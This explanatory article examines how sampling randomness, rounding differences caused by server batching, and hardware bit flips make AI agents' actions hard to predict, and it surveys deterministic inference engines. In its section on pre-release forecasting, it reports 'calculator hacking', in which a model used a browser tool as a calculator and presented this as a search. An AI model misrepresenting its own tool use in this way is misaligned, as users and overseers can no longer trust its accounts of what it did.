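# Sampling noise and hardware faults as threats to the predictability of AI agents

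## How an AI agent's action can differ from what was predicted

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a language model to choose its actions. The program gives the model a task, carries out the step specified in the model's output (such as a web search, a database query, or an edit to a file), adds the result to the model's input, and runs the model again until the task ends. Anyone who deploys an agent relies on a prediction, usually that it will behave in use much as it did in testing.

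A prediction of an AI agent's action can fail even when nobody has changed the agent or its instructions. The software that produces the agent's words usually picks them at random, weighted by the model's scores. The arithmetic that produces those scores involves rounding, which can differ from run to run. Occasionally, a chip stores or computes a wrong value. How much these effects matter depends on who made the prediction and exactly what they predicted.

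### Who predicts, and what

An evaluator who tests an agent before release mostly wants to know how often it will act in a given way. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real conversations with an older OpenAI model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. A second model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies served as the forecast for real use. This procedure predicts a distribution of actions rather than the reply to a particular user, and the team could check the prediction by measuring the same rates after release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was much larger. The forecast for "calculator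 hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a search, was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute that miss mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, so random sampling was not the main cause.

Overseers, meaning whoever approves an agent for a job, may need different kinds of predictability. A manager who watches an agent settle a refund correctly in a trial, and on that basis lets it settle the same refund for real, expects exactly the same action again. A regulator more often wants dangerous failures to stay below a stated rate, whatever else the system does. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of such limits from older industries. US aviation authorities aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion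 flight hours, and SIL 4, a grade in an international safety standard, requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000. The paper keeps safety violations out of its overall reliability score for agents, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would otherwise receive a good score.

Bounds on rare events are hard to test directly. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a smaller number of queries. They estimate the probability that each test query draws out a given bad behaviour, then project how the largest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. Their forecasts cover up to a thousand times more queries than they tested.

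The third predictor is another agent that has to deal with the one being predicted. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, imagine a player, Alice, who can pay to simulate the robot that will play for her opponent, Bob. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the robot might pick its move with a random number generator. If Alice's simulation reproduces the generator's draw, she knows the move and wins every time. If it reveals only the robot's probabilities, she learns that each move has a one-in-three chance, which doesn't help her choose her own.

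The same gap can prevent a deal that would benefit both sides. In a trust game described by Kovařík and colleagues, Alice can lend money to Bob's robot. Each side gains $20,000 if the robot cooperates, and Alice loses $100,000 if it defects, so lending is profitable on average only if the robot cooperates more than five times in six. If Alice can predict only the probability of cooperation, Bob's best choice is a robot that cooperates barely more often than that. Her expected profit is then too small to cover the cost of simulating the robot, and Kovařík and colleagues show that in the only remaining equilibrium she doesn't lend. If she can predict the robot's exact action, the game also has an equilibrium in which both sides gain.

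Noise affects the three kinds of prediction differently. If it changes what the agent does in individual runs, the exact action can't be predicted reliably, but a prediction of how often each action occurs may still be accurate. A bound can hold even if those rates were estimated poorly, as long as the error was on the cautious side, but a rare event that never occurred in testing can violate it.

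### How a language model picks a token

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

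where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can choose. A high temperature flattens the distribution and a low one concentrates it on the top-scoring tokens.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on agent randomness, uses a customer-service agent as an example. Suppose a similar agent's next token can begin one of three actions: look up the order (logit 2.00), escalate the case to a human (1.99), or deny the request (0). A real tokenizer would split these action names into smaller pieces, but that doesn't affect the argument.

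| Temperature | Look up (2.00) | Escalate (1.99) | Deny (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50.0% | 49.0% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 47.1% | 46.6% | 6.4% |
| 2 | 42.3% | 42.1% | 15.6% |

At temperature 1, two independent runs will pick different tokens at this position about 56% of the time. Halving the temperature makes a denial seven times rarer but leaves the choice between the first two actions almost as uncertain.

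A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so software treats it as a special case and takes the token with the highest logit, without a random draw. This is called greedy decoding, and here it means the agent always looks up the order.

When the software does draw at random, it usually uses a pseudo-random generator rather than a physical source of randomness. This is an algorithm whose whole sequence of draws is determined by a starting number, the seed. Many systems use these draws to pick tokens with the Gumbel-max trick, which *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes as the standard method in most modern inference engines (the programs that run trained models). For every candidate token, the engine takes a pseudo-random number u between 0 and 1, converts it into noise by the formula −ln(−ln u), multiplies the noise by the temperature, and adds it to the token's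 logit. The engine then picks the token with the largest total. Over many seeds, it picks each token with exactly its softmax probability.

Suppose a certain seed gives noise of 0.10, 0.60 and 1.20 for the three actions. At temperature 1 the totals are 2.10, 2.59 and 1.20, so the agent escalates. Rerunning it with the same seed and logits gives the same noise and totals, so the agent escalates again. However, the logits may differ between runs, and then the same seed does not guarantee the same action.

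If the second logit rises by 0.02, from 1.99 to 2.01, greedy decoding escalates instead of looking up the order. With the seeded noise above, the totals become 2.10, 2.61 and 1.20, and the pick stays the same. Across all possible seeds, the shift changes the pick about once in 200 draws, because it raises the probability of escalating only from 46.6% to 47.1%. Greedy decoding is therefore more sensitive to small shifts at a near tie, which may surprise people who set the temperature to zero for stability. Away from near ties, greedy decoding is more stable. If the top logit leads by 0.5, a shift of 0.02 cannot change a greedy choice but still has a small chance of changing a seeded draw.

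### Rounding and the order of addition

Rounding during addition can cause a shift of that size. Computers store fractions to a limited number of binary digits, and language models commonly run in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps only seven bits for the fractional part. Just above 1, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 1/128 (about 0.0078) apart, and the computer rounds any result in between to one of them.

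*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 to show that the order of addition can change the result. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043. Adding 1.0 then gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078 because that is nearer than 1. If 0.0016 and 1.0 are added first, their sum, 1.0016, rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1. In a 32-bit format, both orders give the same result for this sum, but the paper also gives an example, the sum of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, where the order matters even at 32 bits.

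Computing a logit takes an enormous number of such additions, and the server running the model may group them differently from one moment to the next, for instance because the number of requests it is handling has changed. Between 2 and 4, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.0156 apart, which is more than the 0.01 gap between the logits for looking up and escalating.

Real models do produce such ties. Yuan and colleagues show where two answers to the same question, both produced by greedy decoding, diverge. In one, the model chose "know", which had a probability of 49.75% against 43.91% for "have". In the other, it chose "have", by 46.65% to 46.64%, and was continuing a different sentence from there on.

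Hydari and Iqbal point out that a processor's output can vary even when it draws no random numbers, because it may be doing the sums in a different order. Fixing the seed therefore has no effect on this variation.

### Faulty hardware

A bit flip occurs when a physical fault, such as a particle strike or a defect in the chip, changes a stored or computed 0 to a 1, or the reverse. The size of the resulting error depends on which bit flips. In bfloat16, flipping the lowest bit of 0.5 gives about 0.504, while flipping the highest exponent bit gives about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

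Some faults crash the program, which makes the failure obvious. Others cause silent data corruption. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) defines this as a program finishing normally, with no sign of an error, but producing output that differs from that of an error-free run.

Error-correcting memory stores check bits alongside the data so that the hardware can find and repair flipped bits. Modern GPUs, the processors that run most language models, usually store 16 check bits for every 256-bit block of data, according to *RangeGuard* (2026). One common scheme uses them to correct any single flipped bit in the block and to detect, but not correct, any two.

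This protection covers values in storage, but not bit flips inside the circuits that multiply and add. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) explains that no check bits exist yet when the sum goes wrong, and the memory then stores the wrong sum just as it would have stored the right one.

How long a fault lasts also matters for an agent. A particle that disturbs one addition spoils only that result, but a bit flip in one of the model's weights, the learned numbers that every computation uses, stays in memory until someone reloads the model. Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, study flips in weights because every later call in the agent's run uses the corrupted weight. They flip two bits at a time because single-error-correcting memory cannot repair two.

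Errors from defective chips are more confusing because they can look random from the outside. A defective chip errs repeatedly, but Mitra and colleagues note that the same workload on the same chip does not go wrong every time, because voltage, temperature and the chip's internal state vary between runs.

### Why small differences grow in an agent

In an ordinary chat, a different token often just changes the wording, but an agent's tokens become actions. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a data agent that queries a database for customers whose status is "active" in one run and "active" or "pending" in the next. The text of the two queries is nearly the same, but they can return different records.

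Once two runs differ, the difference grows, because each token becomes part of the input from which the model computes the next one, and each tool result becomes part of the input for everything after it. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) call the whole record of prompts, outputs and tool results the agent's trajectory. They found that trajectories of coding agents on the same task often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens. After that point, the model is responding to different inputs in the two runs, and only the shared task can make them converge again.

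Longer runs also give an agent more chances to depart from what was predicted. Suppose that at each step an agent has a 0.1% chance of departing from a reference run, such as one that an overseer approved. The chance of at least one departure is just under 10% over 100 steps, about 63% over 1,000 steps (1 − 0.999^1000), and above 99% over 5,000 steps. Keeping it below 5% over 1,000 steps would require a chance per step of about 1 in 20,000.

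This calculation assumes that every step carries the same risk, independent of earlier steps. In practice, the risk varies between steps. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran the same prompts repeatedly while varying the other requests processed alongside them, and recorded how far each token's probability moved. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 moved substantially, while those near 0 or 1 moved much less. Rounding should therefore cause departures mostly at the few tokens where several continuations are reasonably likely. But if the average risk per step stays at 0.1%, spreading it unevenly makes at least one departure slightly more likely.

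Dependence between steps can matter far more. If one machine in ten has a 1% chance of a departure at each step and the other nine have none, the average risk per step is still 0.1%. But only about 10% of runs contain a departure, because all the departures occur in runs on the faulty machine. The 63% figure is therefore a reasonable first estimate for noise spread along a run, but a poor one for a defective chip.

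An agent can depart from the predicted action and still finish the job, for example by wording a message differently or opening two files in the other order. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) makes this distinction for business processes, where technical variation in the model's output need not change the state in which the process ends. For the manager who expected the exact action, the 63% is the chance of being wrong somewhere in the run. An evaluator who predicted a success rate can learn very little from it.

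### What would remove each source

The three sources call for different repairs, and a repair for one leaves the others in place.

The operator can stop sampling from varying between runs by fixing the seed or by decoding greedily, which involves no random draw. Variation from rounding stops when the engine does its additions in the same order every time. Each run then makes the same rounding errors, so the logits are bitwise identical. Computing with more digits makes the differences smaller and near ties less likely to flip, but it does not guarantee that the differences disappear.

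Neither measure fixes a chip that computes wrongly. Someone has to repair or replace it, or have other hardware do the same work. Mitra and colleagues describe how safety-critical systems run two copies of a computation to detect a disagreement, or three to allow a majority vote, though both take a great deal of energy and time. Even so, *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* (2026), a study of computing on encrypted data, concludes that error-correcting codes and redundant execution are not enough to eliminate silent errors. Repeating the work on the same chip is a weaker check than using a second one, since a defective chip may make the same mistake twice.

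These measures apply only to the model and the hardware it runs on. A webpage the agent reads can still change between runs, even if the seed is fixed. Hydari and Iqbal advise anyone testing whether an agent behaves the same way each time to record the results of its tool calls and replay them.

The repairs also depend on one another. Comparing two chips' outputs bit for bit reveals a fault only if two healthy chips would have produced identical outputs, which requires the same seed and the same order of arithmetic. Without both, a mismatch could come from a faulty chip or from one server being busier than the other.

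## The case for making agents repeat exactly

One response to all this variation is to remove as much of it as possible. The model's operator promises that the same request with the same seed will always produce the same logits, bit for bit, and therefore the same tokens. This is usually called deterministic inference. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) note in *Vosti* that the main technique for achieving it went from a blog post to a feature of production software in under a year.

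### What exact repetition makes possible

The most immediate use of exact repetition is debugging. If replies already differ from run to run, a programmer who changes one line of an inference engine and gets a different reply can't tell whether that line caused it. *Batch Invariance*, the manual page for the deterministic mode of the popular open-source engine vLLM, lists debugging first among its reasons for determinism. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) adds that some bugs appear only when a server processes particular requests together.

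Replaying an incident also requires the model to repeat exactly. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong database table, and an investigator has the prompt, the seed and a record of every tool result. The investigator suspects a sentence on a webpage the agent had read, removes it and runs the model again, and this time the agent leaves the table alone. If the model repeats exactly, the sentence made the difference. Otherwise, the agent might have left the table alone anyway, and the investigator needs many runs with the sentence and many without it. Qin and colleagues point out that an operator usually cannot reproduce a request independently of how busy the server was when it first ran.

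Comparisons between models also become less reliable when outputs don't repeat exactly. In *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) changed only the number of GPUs running Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and its accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems moved by more than 4%. A developer could easily mistake a gain of that size for an improvement in the model. They also raise concerns about models that grade other models, since rankings become unreliable if a judge gives the same answer two different marks. Their other concern is teams of agents, where a change in one model's output alters what all the others do next.

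Exact repetition also makes it easy to check whether a company ran the model it advertised. A customer can have someone else run the same request and compare the two outputs byte for byte. *EigenAI* (2026), which describes a service built on this idea, warns that without bit-level reproducibility, an equality check could no longer settle disputes, and the parties would have to rely on "probabilistic agreement".

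The last use is in training. In reinforcement learning, an inference engine generates answers, and a separate training program adjusts the weights so that well-rewarded answers become more likely. In the simplest version, the adjustment is proportional to

E[ R(a) · ∇ log π_train(a) ], with a drawn from π_engine

where R(a) is the reward for answer a, ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the weights, and π is the probability of the answer. The theory assumes that π_train and π_engine are the same. In practice the two programs add numbers up in different orders, so they compute different probabilities from identical weights, and the trainer is correcting a slightly different policy from the one that acted.

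Zhang and colleagues made the training and inference programs agree bit for bit. The model they trained, Qwen3-1.7B, then solved 73% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 60% after ordinary training. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* also reports a higher reward in fewer steps, though each run took 2.4 times as long. Both results come from the same small model and the same set of problems, so the size of the gain for other models and problems is unknown. Other remedies, such as reweighting the answers to correct for the mismatch, need less computation, but Zhang and colleagues list them without comparing them with their own.

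### Why a server at temperature zero still varies

Even at temperature zero, a commercial server can answer the same prompt differently from one minute to the next, because the number of people using the server can change the order in which a chip adds numbers.

A server processes requests together in a batch because this is far more efficient than processing them one at a time. Gond and colleagues measured 845 tokens per second with ten requests in the batch and 931 with eleven. Requests constantly arrive and finish, so the batch size changes with the load, often in the middle of a reply.

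The batch size then affects how the GPU does its sums. Each operation, such as a matrix multiplication, runs as a small program called a kernel. Every number in the result of a matrix multiplication is a sum of thousands of products. When the batch is large, there are enough sums to keep all the GPU's processors busy, and each processor can do whole sums. When the batch is small, some processors would be idle, so the software may use a technique called split-K, which cuts each sum into pieces, computes them on different processors, and adds up the partial results. The software decides whether to split the sums, and into how many pieces, based on the shape of the matrices, which depends on the batch size. It makes similar choices in the kernels for attention (the operation that lets a token draw on earlier ones) and normalization (which rescales the numbers between layers).

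Splitting a sum changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding, as in the earlier bfloat16 example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. Real kernels usually keep the running total in 32 bits, so their discrepancies are smaller. But these discrepancies pass through dozens of layers before reaching the logits, where they can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks higher.

So a user may get a different reply because other users sent more requests. A post from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, made this explanation widely known in September 2025. According to the post, which Willison (2025) quotes, varying load is the primary reason that nearly all such services are nondeterministic, and it affects servers that run on ordinary processors as well as GPUs.

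Any single token is unlikely to change. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compared greedy decoding in batches of different sizes with a fixed reference, counting only the positions before the two texts first differed. Across five models and three sets of problems, between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens flipped. For Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems, the rate was 0.48%. If every position carried that risk independently, only about 9% of 500-token replies would be unchanged. Gond and colleagues ran requests first alone and then under load. The paired replies often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch most pairs matched at almost no positions.

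### Dependence on the batch and dependence on timing

Results can vary between runs even if the hardware doesn't behave randomly. Most kernels would produce the same bits again if an engineer could recreate the whole batch, with the same requests in the same arrangement. The result looks random to a user only because the user can't see or control the other requests in the batch.

Some kernels give different results on identical inputs because they use atomic additions, which let many processors add to the same place in memory, each as soon as it finishes. The order of the additions can therefore differ between two runs of the same work. Before 2025 this was a common explanation for varying replies, but according to the Thinking Machines post, a typical forward pass (one run of the input through the model's layers) usually contains no atomic additions. Gond and colleagues say the same of the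 kernels that language models use for inference.

*Deterministic Inference Is Here*, a post by EigenCloud, the company behind EigenAI, disagrees and says that NVIDIA's standard mathematics libraries use atomic operations by default. Which is right probably depends on the features in use. vLLM, for example, had to replace atomic additions in its code for LoRA, a method of customizing a model with a small set of extra weights. In training, however, atomic additions are a frequent cause of nondeterminism, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model.

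The remedy depends on the cause. If timing makes the outputs vary, the engineer has to replace the kernel, even if every batch is identical. If the batch makes them vary, serving each request alone would be enough but would waste most of the GPU's capacity.

### Chunks, caches, GPUs and experts

Besides varying the batch size, a server cuts long prompts into chunks, and where it cuts may depend on other people's prompts. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, by the group behind SGLang, another popular engine, gives an example with two prompts of 6,000 tokens each and chunks that hold 8,192 tokens. The attention kernel sums over blocks of 2,048 tokens. The first prompt leaves room for 2,192 tokens of the second, which is one full block and 144 tokens of the next, so that next block is split between chunks. If the first prompt had been shorter, the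 cut would have fallen somewhere else. SGLang's deterministic mode cuts only at multiples of the block size and leaves the rest for the next chunk.

Caching matters especially for agents. The engine stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for every token it has processed so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. A later request that begins with the same text can reuse them. But the engine computes these results differently for a prompt, where it processes many tokens together, than for a reply, which it produces one token at a time. While an agent waits for a tool, the server may discard the stored results to free memory. It then recomputes those for the agent's own earlier words as part of a prompt, and the new results can differ from the old ones in their last bits. The agent's next action may therefore depend on how full the server's memory was during the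 wait.

The number of GPUs also affects rounding. Large models often use tensor parallelism, which splits each layer's weights across several GPUs. In some layers, each GPU computes a partial sum for every output, and the GPUs then add their partial sums together. Splitting a sum into eight short pieces on eight GPUs rounds differently from splitting it into two long pieces on two. Kernels whose results don't depend on batch size don't prevent this.

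Mixture-of-experts models add a further complication because they contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. A tiny change in the router's scores can send a token to a different expert, which produces a larger error. Some designs also limit how many tokens an expert may take from a batch. Qin and colleagues note that the computation for one user's token can then depend directly on other users' tokens, not just on rounding differences.

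### Kernels that ignore the batch

As a remedy, Thinking Machines Lab proposed writing kernels that add up each token's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a property called batch invariance. In matrix multiplication, one processor computes each sum from beginning to end instead of sharing it with others, as in split-K. In normalization, a single processor handles all the numbers belonging to one token. This leaves processors idle when the batch is small.

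Published figures for this slowdown vary considerably, partly because some papers report extra time and others lost throughput. SGLang's deterministic mode took 34.35% more time on average at its launch in September 2025, against 61.5% for the original Thinking Machines version. A 34% increase in time is equivalent to a 26% loss of throughput. Gond and colleagues later measured throughput losses of 24% to 36% for the same mode, and Zhang and colleagues found 10% to 33% extra time on four GPUs. LMSYS recommended the mode mainly for debugging and hoped to bring the slowdown below 20%.

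Determinism causes two problems for a busy service that averages don't show. Every request in a batch has to go through the same kernels, so one deterministic request slows the whole batch. When Gond and colleagues added one to ten ordinary requests on SGLang, throughput fell to 415 tokens per second, 56% below the 931 reached when all eleven ran in ordinary mode. Slower service also lengthens queues. At 18 requests per second, the median reply took 10.6 seconds with determinism and 2.84 seconds without it.

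These losses reflect the present kernels more than determinism itself. The batch-invariant matrix multiplication that Gond and colleagues tested was 63% slower than NVIDIA's, but it lacked several optimizations for recent GPUs that are unrelated to the order of addition. EigenCloud reports that its deterministic version reaches 95–98% of the standard throughput. *DeepSeek-V4* reports batch-invariant kernels throughout the model with "minimal performance overhead". For attention it uses two kernels, one that gives each sequence to a single processor and one that spreads a sequence over several when the GPU would otherwise be partly idle. Both add in the same order, so the engine can switch between them without changing any bits. EigenCloud and DeepSeek are reporting on their own systems, but together their results make a fixed loss of a third look unlikely.

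vLLM's mode is still in beta as of late 2026. It runs on recent NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware, and its developers have tested it on several mixture-of-experts models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. When a model runs on several GPUs, the mode fixes the order in which they combine their partial sums.

Even when the order of additions is fixed for a given number of GPUs, two GPUs and four still give different results. Zhang and colleagues deal with this by doing the additions in a fixed binary tree. For a sum in eight pieces, the kernel always adds piece 1 to 2, 3 to 4, 5 to 6 and 7 to 8, then adds neighbouring pairs of results, and then adds the last two. A single GPU can do the whole tree. Two GPUs can each do half, leaving only the final addition for the exchange between them, and four can each do one of the first pairs. The additions are the same however many GPUs share them.

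To test this, Zhang and colleagues ran each mathematics problem under 12 combinations of batch size and GPU count, with a fixed seed. Standard inference on Qwen3-8B gave 12 different replies. Batch-invariant kernels reduced that to about eight, and adding the tree reduced it to one. Using both took 22% to 63% longer than standard inference.

### Checking tokens afterwards

Gond and colleagues think batch-invariant kernels slow generation too much for the benefit they bring. Most tokens come out the same without them, and only some requests, such as evaluations, safety audits and regression tests, need exact repetition. Their system, LLM-42, therefore generates tokens with the ordinary fast kernels and checks them before the user sees them.

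The check works because most kernels add numbers in the same order whenever their input has the same shape. Suppose the engine has one token already known to be repeatable and has quickly generated three more. It runs the model again over these four tokens, in a pass that always has the same size. This checking pass produces its own choice for each of the three new tokens and for one additional token. If all three match, the engine releases them along with the additional token. If the second one differs, the engine keeps the first, uses the checking pass's choice for the second, discards the third, and continues from there. It also replaces the stored keys and values with those from the checking pass, since small errors in them could affect later tokens. Every pass produces at least one new token, so the process can't get stuck.

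Checking many tokens together takes much less time per token than generating them one by one, but a longer window wastes more work when an early token fails. The engine had to regenerate about 7% of tokens with 32-token windows and 46% with 256-token windows. Gond and colleagues solved this by checking short windows from several requests in one pass. In the test where one of eleven requests needed determinism, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, close to the ordinary mode's 931. When every request needed determinism, it still beat SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight workloads.

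Chu and colleagues go further and check only the tokens that might change. If a change of batch can move any logit by at most ε, the runner-up can overtake the leading token only when the lead is below 2ε, because in the worst case the leader drops by ε while the runner-up rises by ε. Their system, MarginGate, measures the lead at each step and calls the checker only when the lead is below a threshold.

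For Llama-3.1-8B, the largest shift seen during calibration was 0.91, which suggests a threshold of about 1.8. In the full test, a threshold of 2.0 still left 1.7% of replies different from the reference, so the calibration had evidently missed some larger shifts. Of the thresholds tested, only 4.0 made all the replies match. At 4.0, the checker ran on 18.56% of steps and replies took 29.0% longer, compared with 64.6% longer for LLM-42, a rival system, on the same machine. The LLM-42 figure is close to what Gond and colleagues' own numbers imply for their least favourable workload.

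The saving depends on the model. With a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, MarginGate had to check half of all steps and added 84.5% extra time, compared with 72.0% for LLM-42. In about a tenth of that model's flips, the token from the reference run was not among the top 50 candidates in the other run, so flips do not always come from a near tie between two tokens.

MarginGate also guarantees less than full determinism. Its threshold comes from tests on a sample of prompts, and an unfamiliar prompt could produce a larger shift. It handles only greedy decoding. On the steps it skips, the logits still depend on the batch, so they may differ between runs even though the text repeats. Repeating the text is enough to replay an agent's actions, but the training method described above needs identical probabilities.

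### A definition, and a proof that meets it

With so many partial remedies, it is easy to lose track of what "deterministic" is supposed to mean. Qin and colleagues offer a definition that doesn't mention batches, chunks or caches. Fix a configuration W, which covers the model's weights, the number formats, and everything about the hardware and software that can affect the values. For each request, write down the sequence of pairs (ℓ, y) that it receives, where ℓ is the full set of logits at a position and y is the token that the engine picked. Call this sequence the request's view. The system is deterministic if, for any two requests with the same prompt and the same starting state of the sampler, in any two executions under W,

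view₁ ⪯ view₂ or view₂ ⪯ view₁

where ⪯ means "is an initial part of" and two sets of logits count as equal only if every bit agrees. The condition allows one run to stop sooner than the other, but as far as both have got, they must be identical.

Qin and colleagues tested existing engines by comparing their logits as the batch and chunk size changed. They also compared tokens generated one at a time with the same tokens read as a prompt, and fresh runs with runs that reused a cached beginning. They tested each engine with FlashAttention 3, a fast library of attention kernels, and with kernels written in Triton, a programming language for GPUs.

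On Llama-3.1-8B the deterministic modes did well. vLLM's matched on every comparison with either set of kernels, and so did SGLang's with FlashAttention 3. SGLang's mode with Triton kernels failed almost completely on one test, matching in only 3 of 384 comparisons between generated and prompt tokens. On Gemma3-4B, a small model from Google, every production mode had mismatches in every category:

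| Gemma3-4B, matching comparisons | Batch | Chunks | Generated vs prompt | Cached beginning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, ordinary mode | 70/296 | 0/90 | 5/384 | 3/14 |
| vLLM batch-invariant, FlashAttention 3 | 193/296 | 0/90 | 5/384 | 11/14 |
| vLLM batch-invariant, Triton | 242/296 | 0/90 | 192/384 | 13/14 |
| SGLang deterministic, FlashAttention 3 | 206/296 | 70/90 | 5/384 | 10/14 |
| SGLang deterministic, Triton | 256/296 | 70/90 | 3/384 | 9/14 |
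| Vosti | 296/296 | 90/90 | 384/384 | 14/14 |

One cause is that, in some of Gemma's layers, each token attends only to a window of recent tokens. FlashAttention 3 uses a length bound for the whole batch to determine whether it must enforce that window, and the result also changes how it divides the sums. One long request can therefore change the arithmetic for a short one in the same batch.

A mismatch means that at least one bit differed somewhere in the logits, and most such differences would not change the token. vLLM guarantees only that results do not depend on the batch, so the other three columns measure properties it never promised. Its list of tested models includes Llama 3.1 but not Gemma 3. Even so, an operator who turned on a batch-invariant mode for Gemma and expected exact replay would have been wrong, and could not have told from the output.

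Vosti, the engine that Qin and colleagues built to satisfy their definition, passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven Llama and Gemma models. It chooses its kernels at startup and never adapts them to the load. It reuses cached values only after checking that they were computed from exactly the same tokens.

The accompanying proof has two parts. The first, about the engine, works by induction. It assumes that every stored key and value equals what a fresh run on the same tokens would have computed. The next step then starts from the same inputs as a fresh run, so if the kernels give equal outputs for equal inputs, the new logits and stored values also match, and the assumption holds for the following step. The second part shows that the kernels do give equal outputs for equal inputs. For matrix multiplication, an automatic checker confirms that a row goes through the same operations in the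 same order whether it is inside a large batch or on its own. Sampling adds no further variation, because the chosen token depends only on the logits and the sampler's state. The engine is about 14,000 lines of code, and the proof is about 65,000.

The proof assumes that the compiler turns the kernels into correct machine code, that the link between the two parts is sound, and that no value in the attention calculation overflows to infinity, which the engine doesn't check while running. It also assumes that the GPU computes what its instructions specify, so the guarantee doesn't cover bit flips or defective chips.

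The guarantee also doesn't carry over from one kind of GPU, number format or compiler version to another. Vosti doesn't yet support models spread over several GPUs or mixture-of-experts models, which rules out many of the largest ones. It generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic mode and both engines' ordinary modes.

### Across different hardware

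Outputs are harder to reproduce on a different type of chip than in a different batch, because chips can differ in how they combine multiplication, addition and rounding. EigenCloud found that outputs always matched on GPUs of the same architecture and never matched across architectures. In its post, it attributes the mismatch to physics and concludes that nobody can engineer around it.

Karim (2026), in *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic*, avoided order-dependent rounding errors by replacing floating-point numbers with integers. Adding integers involves no rounding, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result. Karim's program converts a model's weights to integers once, then uses only integers, with exact rules for rounding whenever it rescales a result. A model with half a billion parameters produced identical logits on an Apple processor and an AMD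 one, and a model with 106 billion parameters gave the same output on three machines as on one.

Exact repetition makes the model slower. The fastest version took 11.4 seconds to process 512 tokens with the smaller model. The integer model's top token also differed from the floating-point original's at 3 of 512 positions, all near ties.

Switching to integers is not enough to make an agent repeat exactly. *Signed but Steerable* (2026), a study of AI systems that run offline on small devices, found that none of the setups it measured repeated bit for bit, including one that used 8-bit integers. That setup's results varied with the other inputs in the batch, presumably because it chose its scaling factor from the largest value present. Karim argues more generally that exact repetition depends on the program specifying every width, rounding rule and order of operations, and that avoiding floating-point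 numbers is neither necessary nor sufficient for that.

### Whether determinism is necessary and sufficient for trust

*On the Foundations of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) claims that determinism is necessary and sufficient for trustworthy AI.

The second half of the claim is easy to refute on any ordinary meaning of "trustworthy". Qin and colleagues give a counterexample themselves: an engine that ignores its input and always returns zeros is perfectly deterministic. So is an agent that reveals a customer's address every time it receives a certain request. Determinism does let anyone demonstrate the fault by repeating the request, but somebody first has to think of making that request and know that the answer is wrong. Repeating a computation shows what the system did, but not whether it should have done it. Karim acknowledges that bit-identical results provide neither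 privacy nor a better model, and that protection against a dishonest server still needs further work.

The claim that trust requires exact repetition is more plausible, but it holds only for checks that compare outputs byte by byte. If two honest machines can produce different outputs, a mismatch doesn't prove cheating, and a cheat can always blame rounding. Other checks can tolerate such differences. The "probabilistic agreement" that *EigenAI* dismisses is weaker evidence, but it is still evidence. Some grounds for trust don't involve repeating a computation at all. OpenAI's forecasts of how often a model would misbehave, described earlier, can be tested without reproducing any replies, and a regulator who sets a limit on dangerous failures can also work with rates.

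Someone who wants an agent to repeat an exact action, such as a manager who approved a particular refund, needs determinism. So does someone who wants to settle a dispute by comparing outputs. Both also need the same weights, the complete input, the recorded tool results, and a working chip.

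## The case for treating an agent as a distribution of actions

Most people who rely on an agent cannot arrange all the conditions it needs to repeat its actions exactly. A company that rents a model over the internet controls neither the chip nor the other requests in the batch. Even an agent that repeats exactly will rarely receive the same input twice, because customers phrase the same request in many ways. The company therefore needs to know how often the agent will succeed over the next ten thousand requests. It can estimate this probability only from a limited number of trials, so it also needs an error bar.

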